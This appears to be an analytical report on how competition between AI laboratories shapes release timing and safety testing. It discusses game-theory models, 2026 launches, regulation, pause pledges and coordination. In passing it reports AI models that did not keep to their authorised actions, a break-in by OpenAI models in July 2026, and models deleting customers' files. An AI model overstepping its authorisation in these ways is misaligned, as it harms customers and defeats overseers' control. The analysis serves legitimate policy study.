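If OpenAI had originally planned to launch GPT-5.2 by the end of December, it moved the release forward by at most 20 days. Those days could still have been a large part of the final testing, since the company had released GPT-5.1 only 29 days earlier. But the earlier release may not have reduced safety testing at all. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, a repost of The Verge's report, describes the model as ready for release at the start of December. The employees who wanted more time may have wanted a better product rather than a safer one.

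OpenAI sped up, which is a problem for Qi's theory that a firm takes its time once it has lost the race. Brunnermeier and Morgan's experiment is a closer match, since its players reacted quickly to a rival's move while there was still something left to win.

### Delays and limited releases

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship, to the public in October 2026. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the launch after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

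OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The abandoned date was sometime in October, so this was between two and a half and seven weeks later. In the meantime, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Google opened Carbon to all its customers. OpenAI therefore accepted being some weeks behind its rivals, which it is unlikely to have done if a short lead were worth as much as in Qi's example.

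That is only one delay, and even a company in a fierce race may not want to release a model early if it has a serious fault. A model that oversteps its instructions could drive customers away by damaging their systems. The decision is evidence that OpenAI would wait when testing found a problem, but weaker evidence of how long it would keep looking if the first tests found nothing.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that his company had also delayed a model in its Muse series because of concerns about safety and security.

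The shelved launch also allows a rough version of the earlier test of whether a rival moves its launch when a setback hits only one firm. If OpenAI had been the only competitor that Anthropic feared, Anthropic could have used the delay to work longer on Fable 5.2. Instead, it released the model 69 days after Fable 5.1, compared with 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But Anthropic was also worried about Google, and nobody outside the company knows when it originally planned to launch.

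#### Opening a model in stages

A company can also release a model to a few customers first. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to members of Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity customers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra was the first OpenAI model that the company classed as having critical cybersecurity capability.

9to5Mac's *GPT-6* reports that the limited stage lasted a day before business customers and subscribers to the more expensive plans began to get the model, followed a few hours later by subscribers to the $20 plan. A day is long enough to notice that a service is crashing but too short to find a fault that appears only after weeks of use, so the staged launch did little to replace testing beforehand.

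Google waited longer before making Gemini 4 Carbon generally available. FORSMILE's Japanese newsletter *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026) reports that Google announced the model on 28 October for selected cyber defenders and took part in voluntary testing by the US government. General release followed on 10 November. Google gave no reason for the restriction, so it may have wanted time for safety work, adding computing capacity or both.

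Carbon also shows how much a launch date depends on the definition. Google announced Carbon 12 days before Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, but didn't release it generally until a day after Fable's launch.

AI laboratories offer some models, or less restricted versions of them, only to approved customers. Anthropic sells its top model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes a similar restriction on GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers.

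AI companies can sell the less dangerous part of a product while they use safeguards to hold back the rest, but theories of release timing treat release as a single act. Releasing only part of a product weakens the conflict between speed and safety if the safeguards work, but if they fail, the company has released the dangerous part as well.

### How long a lead lasts

A performance lead can be very short. When Google announced Carbon on 28 October, it claimed first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking of AI models, with a score of 59. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and took first place with 65. Google's lead over Anthropic lasted 12 days and ended the day before most customers could use Carbon.

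A market lead probably lasts longer than a lead in a ranking, but it isn't permanent. Altman declared the code red three years after ChatGPT's release, reportedly amid falling traffic and fears of losing users to Google. The leader in Qi's example has a fixed share of the market, so it would not face this risk.

Business customers have a reason to stay with the model they already use, because switching takes work. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that software written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can stop working with Haiku 5.5, even though both are Anthropic models. Moving to another company's model probably takes at least as much work. However, Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that businesses were shifting towards cheaper models.

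A company that has fallen behind can also respond by lowering its prices. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, 20 per cent below those of GPT-6 Astra. Because matching a price requires no testing, companies that can compete this way may have less need to rush a launch, although lower profits also leave less money for testing.

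A company that launches later on the same day as a rival can also benefit by spoiling the rival's claim to be ahead, even if few customers would have switched that day. Companies usually publish tables in which their new model beats the competition, and CzechCrunch's *Válka o AI se už měří na minuty* points out that the simultaneous launches on 22 September got in the way of such comparisons.

This evidence suggests a first-mover share much closer to 50 than to 70 per cent. With a smaller share, firms release later, but still earlier than they would without a rival. In Qi's example, a first-mover share of 55 per cent moves the first release from date 0.38 to 1.05, when the product has reached 65 per cent of full quality. A firm with no rival would wait until 2.40.

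That comparison is limited because each firm in Qi's example releases only once. OpenAI and Anthropic each had ten or more release days in less than 11 months, so a company that loses one race is already preparing for the next and loses less from a delay. Frequent releases also mean that a laboratory could cut a few days of testing many times a year.

### Taking a release back

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly, whereas most of the theories assume that a firm cannot undo a release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it for all users three days later, after a US government export-control directive, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026).

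Withdrawing a model disrupts customers who have built it into their products, and companies normally avoid doing so. OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model. Anthropic's suspension shows that a laboratory can withdraw a model within days, but the government forced the suspension, so it doesn't show that a laboratory would choose to do this.

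Frequent updates are a gentler way to repair faults. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol one week after GPT-6 Sol, at the same price. A company that expects to replace a model so soon may let customers find the remaining faults. Choi and colleagues describe the same temptation in a firm that learns from an early launch. Until the update arrives, the faults cause damage that it does not undo, such as deleting a customer's files.

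None of this helps with downloadable models, such as Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral published on 29 October 2026. The assumption that release is final fits these models well, but it applies to models like Claude and GPT only where the harm itself is irreversible.

### Stock-market listings and company events

Anthropic's stock-market listing is a plausible release deadline, because a company about to sell shares would want investors to see its best product. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the same week it began presenting itself to investors. It completed the listing a week later at $83 a share, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026).

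A deadline could explain the shorter gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's releases were becoming more frequent anyway. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) puts the average gap between Anthropic's models at 46 days in the first half of 2026 and 26 days in the second half, up to 22 September. One launch is not enough to separate the effect of the listing from that trend.

A stock market listing is also a deadline, but only for the company being listed. OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027, so the date of Anthropic's listing affected Anthropic directly and OpenAI only through what Anthropic might do. A rival could still take advantage of that date. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in the week that Anthropic completed its listing, when a strong competing product might have worried investors, but there is no report that OpenAI chose the launch date for that reason.

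The Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, comes closer to a shared date. Both companies had advertisements connected with the game on Sunday 8 February 2026, three days after they released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Each had a reason to offer something new by the time millions of viewers saw its name. This could explain why the two launches fell in the same week without either company reacting to the other, but it does not explain why they fell in the same hour.

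Companies also set dates for themselves. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, in the week of DevDay, its conference for software developers. Since it had released GPT-6 Sol a week before, it seems unlikely that both models happened to be finished on those days. OpenAI may have held GPT-6.1 Sol for the conference, or released GPT-6 Sol early to respond to Anthropic.

Rivals' events can also affect release dates. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual conference. A launch a week later would have followed Google's announcements and might have received less attention. If this is why OpenAI insisted on its date, the conference was effectively a deadline for OpenAI, although Google chose the conference date for its own reasons.

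OpenAI's planned stock market listing offers a better test than any of these cases. If listings act as deadlines, OpenAI's launches should come closer together in the months before it sells shares. Anthropic has no upcoming listing, so its launches should show no such change.

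## Rules and agreements that could lengthen testing

In Qi's example, the first firm releases at time 0.38 because from then on a firm earns more by leading than by following. A regulator can delay that release by banning early releases or changing what firms earn from them. Rivals can also agree to wait, but only if each can tell whether the other is keeping its word.

### Minimum standards

A minimum standard does not change L(t), F(t) or M(t), but it rules out the dates on which a product would fail it. Qi calculates that society would do best if both firms released at 2.64, when a product has reached 93 per cent of full quality. That date is slightly later than the 2.40 a lone firm would choose, because society also counts the harm from a release, which is again (1 − q)². If the law required 93 per cent of full quality, both firms would release at 2.64, and each would earn 0.357 instead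 of 0.215.

Qi also claims that any weaker standard is better than none, as long as it requires more than the quality reached at 0.38. This overlooks that a weak standard can make the second firm's product worse. For each product, the preprint's welfare measure takes half the market value, subtracts the harm and discounts the result. Without a standard, the first product contributes −0.29 and the second 0.35, a total of about 0.06. Under a standard of 50 per cent, both firms release as soon as they meet it, at 0.69, and the total falls to zero. A standard reliably improves on having no rule only if it is above about 52 per cent.

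Good standards are difficult to write, and Qi notes that the European bodies responsible for the AI Act's technical standards have repeatedly run late. A company that cannot find out what a standard requires can only wait, so a vague standard may work like a waiting period. A standard also applies only where the law does, so a firm can release elsewhere first and keep racing for customers there. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of advanced AI. The law that replaced it in 2025 requires disclosures but no tests.

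### Waiting periods

A waiting period fixes the time between submitting a product for review and releasing it. Qi claims that this makes products worse. In the preprint, a firm must stop work on its product when it submits it, as drug companies do when they apply for approval. Firms still race to release first, so they submit earlier to make up for the wait. With a waiting period of 0.19, the first firm would submit at 0.19 and still release at 0.38. Its product would have only 17 per cent of full quality, compared with 32 per cent without the rule.

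The preprint's equations do not support this. A waiting period of length Δ postpones the profits of the leader and the follower equally, so it multiplies both payoffs by e^(−rΔ). If a is the date of the first submission, leading and following pay the same when

e^(−rΔ) × 0.7g(a) = e^(−rΔ) × 0.215.

The factor cancels, so a is still 0.38. The first firm submits the same product on the same date as before and releases it at 0.57. The follower still submits at 2.40. The rule delays both products without making them worse.

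Firms would submit earlier if a shared deadline limited how late they could release. Suppose a product released after date 1 earns nothing and the review takes 0.25. The follower then has to submit by 0.75 instead of 1. As with any earlier cutoff, the leader also submits sooner, at 0.24 instead of 0.29. The first product's quality falls from 25 to 21 per cent and the second's from 63 to 53 per cent. Qi's warning therefore applies more to a toy maker with a Christmas season than to a firm that can release at any time of year.

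In Qi's account, the result reverses if firms may keep working during the wait. The first firm then submits its application at 0.38 and uses the extra 0.19 to improve its product, which reaches the market at 44 per cent of full quality. But a firm that can keep working has no reason to delay its application. It could apply at 0.19 and release at 0.38 as before, so a short waiting period would have no effect.

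A longer waiting period would lengthen testing, because no firm can apply before it starts work. With a waiting period of 1, both firms would apply at the outset and release together at time 1, with 63 per cent of full quality. The regulator could make a shorter wait effective by starting it only after a product passed a basic standard.

Qi's calculation also assumes that reviewers find nothing. Even if the first firm submitted at 0.19, raising the harm from its product from 0.47 to 0.68, a review that removed a third of that harm would cancel the increase. If the firm still submits at 0.38, repairing any fault that reviewers find makes the product safer. Qi concedes that a review might do more good than harm if it screened out bad products.

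A better argument against freezing products arises when progress is uncertain. A firm still working towards a standard can respond to a setback by working longer, but a firm that has already submitted its product can neither do that nor use an improvement its engineers discover the following week.

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a filing and security assessment before offering generative AI services to the public. Qi treats this as a review of a frozen product. China could provide evidence on whether such reviews lead companies to submit weaker models, but Qi leaves open whether this has happened there.

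### Taxes and liability

A charge for harm reduces the leader's payoff most at early dates, when the product is least safe. Qi considers a tax equal to the harm multiplied by the firm's market share. Under this tax, a firm that released first at 0.38 would lose 0.10 instead of earning 0.215. The follower's product is nearly finished when it comes out, so its payoff falls only from 0.215 to 0.213. The leader's payoff equals the follower's only at 0.78, when the product has reached 54 per cent of full quality.

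The tax moves the first release only 18 per cent of the way to the optimum of 2.64, but it recovers 54 per cent of the lost welfare because harm falls fastest at early dates. Qi calculates the 54 per cent by assuming that both firms release at the earlier date. Counting the follower's later release halves the welfare loss but leaves the percentage recovered almost unchanged.

The tax makes a bad product expensive, but the first firm still gets 70 per cent of the market. Scaling the tax by market share also weakens it. If each firm had to pay for all the harm from its own product, the first release would come at 0.87.

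Qi recommends combining the tax with a minimum standard. In the example, a standard of 93 per cent is enough by itself, but the tax would help if the regulator set the standard too low. With a standard of 50 per cent and no tax, both firms release at 0.69. Adding the tax makes sharing the market that early less profitable than releasing second, so one firm releases at 0.78 and the other keeps working until 2.54.

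#### How much liability

Courts can also make firms pay for harm. As in the earlier example, a lone firm makes the right choice for society if its share of the damage equals its share of the benefit, so full liability would make it too cautious. Choi and colleagues write the condition as

liability = D / (1 + C),

where D is the damage to society and C is what consumers gain from a safe product for every 1 that the firm earns.

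The formula also aligns two firms' joint profits with society's interest, but it doesn't stop either firm from trying to get ahead. If D is 2 and C is 1, the formula sets liability at 1. In the earlier case, the two products have identical risks and a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, the test is perfect, and an early launcher gets an 80 per cent share. With liability at 1, both firms launch early, although both would earn more by waiting.

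With liability above about 1.06, both firms waiting is also an equilibrium, and above about 1.31 it is the only one. Higher liability can therefore end this race, but it has to be almost a third higher than the formula gives. Where tests are imperfect, liability that high could lead a firm to abandon a product that society would be better off having.

A regulator also has to know how dangerous the product is. Choi and colleagues cite work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), who find that a tax on harm falls short when regulators cannot observe what developers believe about the risks. They propose separate rules for experiments and for public release.

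#### Making a lead worth less

Governments could instead reduce the reward for being first. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because customers with good alternatives are harder to lock in. They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that AI systems become less alike and less likely to share the same faults.

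Qi argues that an open release by a slower firm can hurry the leader. This is compatible with the view that open models can slow a race. Firms wait longer when a lead is worth little from the start, but a firm that expects its lead to lose value once a free competitor arrives will treat that arrival as a deadline. A steady supply of open models should therefore do more to slow a race than the prospect of a single large release.

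### Promises by companies

Suppose both firms in Qi's example promise not to release before 2.40. If they keep the promise, each earns 0.358. A firm that released just before that date would earn 0.501, so the promise is believable only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 0.143, or 40 per cent of what the firm earns by keeping it. Without such a penalty, each firm expects the other to break its promise, and the first release comes at 0.38, as it would with no promise.

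The preprint's appendix makes promises look safer than this. It considers a firm that breaks its promise at 0.38 and would earn less than if it had waited. But the temptation to break a promise is greatest just before the promised date, when the product is almost finished and the rival is still waiting.

If the firms compete again with each new generation of products, the penalty for a single breach can be a race in every later generation. A firm that breaks its promise gains 0.143 once and then loses 0.143 in each later generation, because it earns 0.215 instead of 0.358. It will keep the promise if it values each generation at least half as much as the one before. That is a modest requirement, but the penalty won't deter a laboratory that expects its next system to decide the whole market, because it expects no later competition.

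A rival also has to notice a breach. Outsiders can see when a company launches a product but not how thoroughly it tested it. A company that promised six weeks of tests could stop testing after two and still launch on the agreed day. Promises about launch dates are therefore easier to enforce than promises about testing, but they don't guarantee that the testing gets done.

#### OpenAI's exception

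In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. The company promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

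The case for the exception is that one company's safeguards do less good once people can get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. The objection is that the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable, and it would have a commercial interest in finding that they were not.

Whether the exception would deter a rival depends on how much OpenAI's response would hurt that rival. Firms hold back together because each knows that the other can respond to an early move. In Qi's example, though, a firm that has lost the race does best to take its time, so the exception would deter nobody. The promise to acknowledge any change is useful either way, because rivals would not have to guess whether OpenAI had made one.

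#### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities, but it dropped this commitment when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports. According to Qi, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing.

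Qi sees the change as confirming that voluntary commitments fail under competition. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Earlier that month, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma had resigned from Anthropic. In a letter quoted by Choi and colleagues, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not mention the pause pledge in that passage, so the quote is evidence of pressure inside the company but not of why the policy changed.

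Kaplan's argument depends on how much a single laboratory can reduce the danger. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone reduces it somewhat, but far less than a common rule would, and bears the commercial cost by itself.

A commitment to pause only when in the lead applies when delay does a laboratory the least competitive harm. A laboratory six months ahead can use several of those months for tests and still release first. Two laboratories that are level do not have this spare time, so the commitment lapses when the race is closest. If each company's restraint depends on what the other does, a mistaken belief about the rival could be enough to end it.

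### Stopping development together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that the companies could enforce such an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why enforcement would be hard.

Their model is about stopping development, not releasing a product. Two firms improve their technology at the same speed and earn profits from it throughout. Each can permanently stop development and keep selling what it has. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger depends on the most advanced technology and disappears only when both firms have stopped.

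Delaying releases would therefore achieve nothing in this model if the firms kept developing in private. In Qi's example, all the harm comes from releases, so a delay could help even if private development continued. Real AI systems can be dangerous both during development and after release, as the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed.

#### When each firm can see the other stop

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race has an upper limit if each firm can immediately see when the other stops. When the firms are level, a little more progress by one firm raises its profits by some proportion if its rival's technology stays the same. Both firms stop by the time the risk of disaster rises to match that proportional gain. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too.

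The leading technology always advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started.

One of their examples uses a contest in which a better technology brings both a larger prize and a larger share of it. At the values they use for illustration, a small advance raises profits at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are level, and the risk of disaster grows as 0.2e^(0.4t). The upper limit is where the two are equal:

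0.2e^(0.4t) = 0.8, and so t = ln(4)/0.4 ≈ 3.47.

The lower limit is about 1.91. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, both firms stop at the upper limit.

| Where development stops | Chance that disaster has struck by then |
|---|---|
| 1.01, if the firms always split the prize equally | 22% |
| 1.91, the lower limit | 44% |
| 3.47, the upper limit | 78% |

A race can therefore remain very dangerous even with perfect monitoring. In this example, making profits depend less on being ahead would reduce the danger much more. The percentages come from the values chosen for the example and are not estimates for AI.

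#### When news travels slowly

A firm may not learn that its rival has stopped until after a delay. In the meantime, the rival's technology improves and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh study this delay with a second example, in which the risk is constant and disaster strikes after one unit of time on average. The risk is so high that both firms would like to stop immediately. Racing forever is worth 1.18 to a firm, compared with 10 if both firms stop immediately.

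If news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, racing forever is an equilibrium in which disaster is certain. If the average delay is shorter, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. This limit is surprisingly long given how quickly disaster tends to strike, because safety is worth so much more than the race that a firm will stop even if the news has only about a 6 per cent chance of reaching its rival in time.

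Some delay remains even with fast monitoring, because each firm would rather stop second and keep improving its technology until it learns that the other has stopped. Each therefore waits for the other, and development continues past the upper limit. If monitoring is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the observation lag.

#### When a rival might never stop

Each firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever it saw. The following table uses the same example. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

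| Average delay of the news | Both firms race forever if trust is below | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.25 | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Between the two thresholds, both racing forever and stopping together immediately are equilibria.

Faster news of a rival's stop can make a race more likely, although even faster news can make it less likely. Suppose two firms each see a 9 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes 2 units of time on average, they can stop together. If it takes 1.25, they are certain to race, because each now loses less by continuing until the other's stop is confirmed. If it takes 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a willing rival will soon follow.

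More trust helps in every row. With trust at 50 per cent and an average delay of 2, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent. Trust does not help if the rival is the kind that never stops, because it will carry on until disaster strikes.

The thresholds are low because the example assumes extreme danger, so they should not reassure anyone about real companies. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm cannot restart after stopping, but AI laboratories can, as the brief pauses in the summer of 2026 showed. A real agreement would therefore need monitoring for as long as it lasted.

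### Giving defenders a head start

A staged release can also give people time to prepare for a dangerous model. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study AI models that can find security flaws in software. Such a model can help defenders repair flaws or attackers exploit them. The laboratory releasing the model chooses how long defenders have it while attackers have only the previous one.

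An attacker has to find a flaw and turn it into a working attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Each week, each side attempts one step, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model. A step with a 0.25 chance of success each week, for example, takes four weeks on average.

Landolt and colleagues estimate these probabilities for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview. Adding up the average time for each step gives the following results for a single flaw.

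| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working attack after | Defender ships a repair after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the new model to both sides speeds up both but increases the attacker's lead. The defender gets ahead if it alone has the model and stays behind if neither side does.

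Landolt and colleagues find that the best head start is 12 weeks when there is one flaw to repair and 24 weeks when there are two. The 24-week head start reduces the share of weeks with an attack from 34 to 27 per cent. When they varied the estimated capabilities, some head start was better than none in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on which pair of models they compared.

The exact length is less certain. The probabilities are estimates by five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, based on published test results. The laboratory's loss from waiting is also assumed to be 0.05 a week, on a scale where a fully exposed flaw does damage of 1 a week. A 24-week head start improves the defender's position by 3.48, so the laboratory would do better to release immediately if it lost more than 0.145 for each week it waited.

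Competition could easily raise the cost that far. If another laboratory sold an equally capable model to everyone, attackers would no longer be a generation behind, so the first laboratory would lose customers for nothing. Landolt and colleagues leave rival laboratories to future work. Qi sketches an extension in which limited releases become shorter as the advantage of being first grows.

Anthropic tried such a head start with Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before general release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. The limited stage for GPT-6 Astra was too short for anyone to write, test and distribute a fix for a newly found flaw.

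Giving defenders a head start also lets the laboratory keep part of the reward for being early. It can charge defenders and announce its model while it continues testing, so it loses less by waiting than it would in a game with a single release date. But the arrangement only works if attackers cannot obtain the model through a leak or a careless customer.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. Coordination on pace was still a proposal in early October.

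Embedded evaluators could see things that can't be learned from a launch date, including how long a company tests its models and whether it has really stopped training. This information could slow a race only if it reached rivals in time to influence their launches. Competitors would learn nothing from a report made only to the host company, and a public report six months later would come too late.

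Telling rivals everything about a company's progress could speed up the race, as the leak did in the earlier example of two firms working in secret. Evaluators would do better to confirm that a company was keeping an agreed pause or had not finished its tests, without revealing how good its next model was. Even these confirmations would reveal some information, because a competitor that stopped receiving them could guess that a launch was near.

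The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does less to help rivals observe each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor who reports to a company's board may improve that company's testing, but a competitor deciding whether to wait learns nothing from the audit unless the findings are published quickly.

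Coordination would also have to include companies abroad and companies that see no need for it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. That month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each country can use such a channel to tell the other about an accident within hours, but not to check whether the other's laboratories have slowed down.
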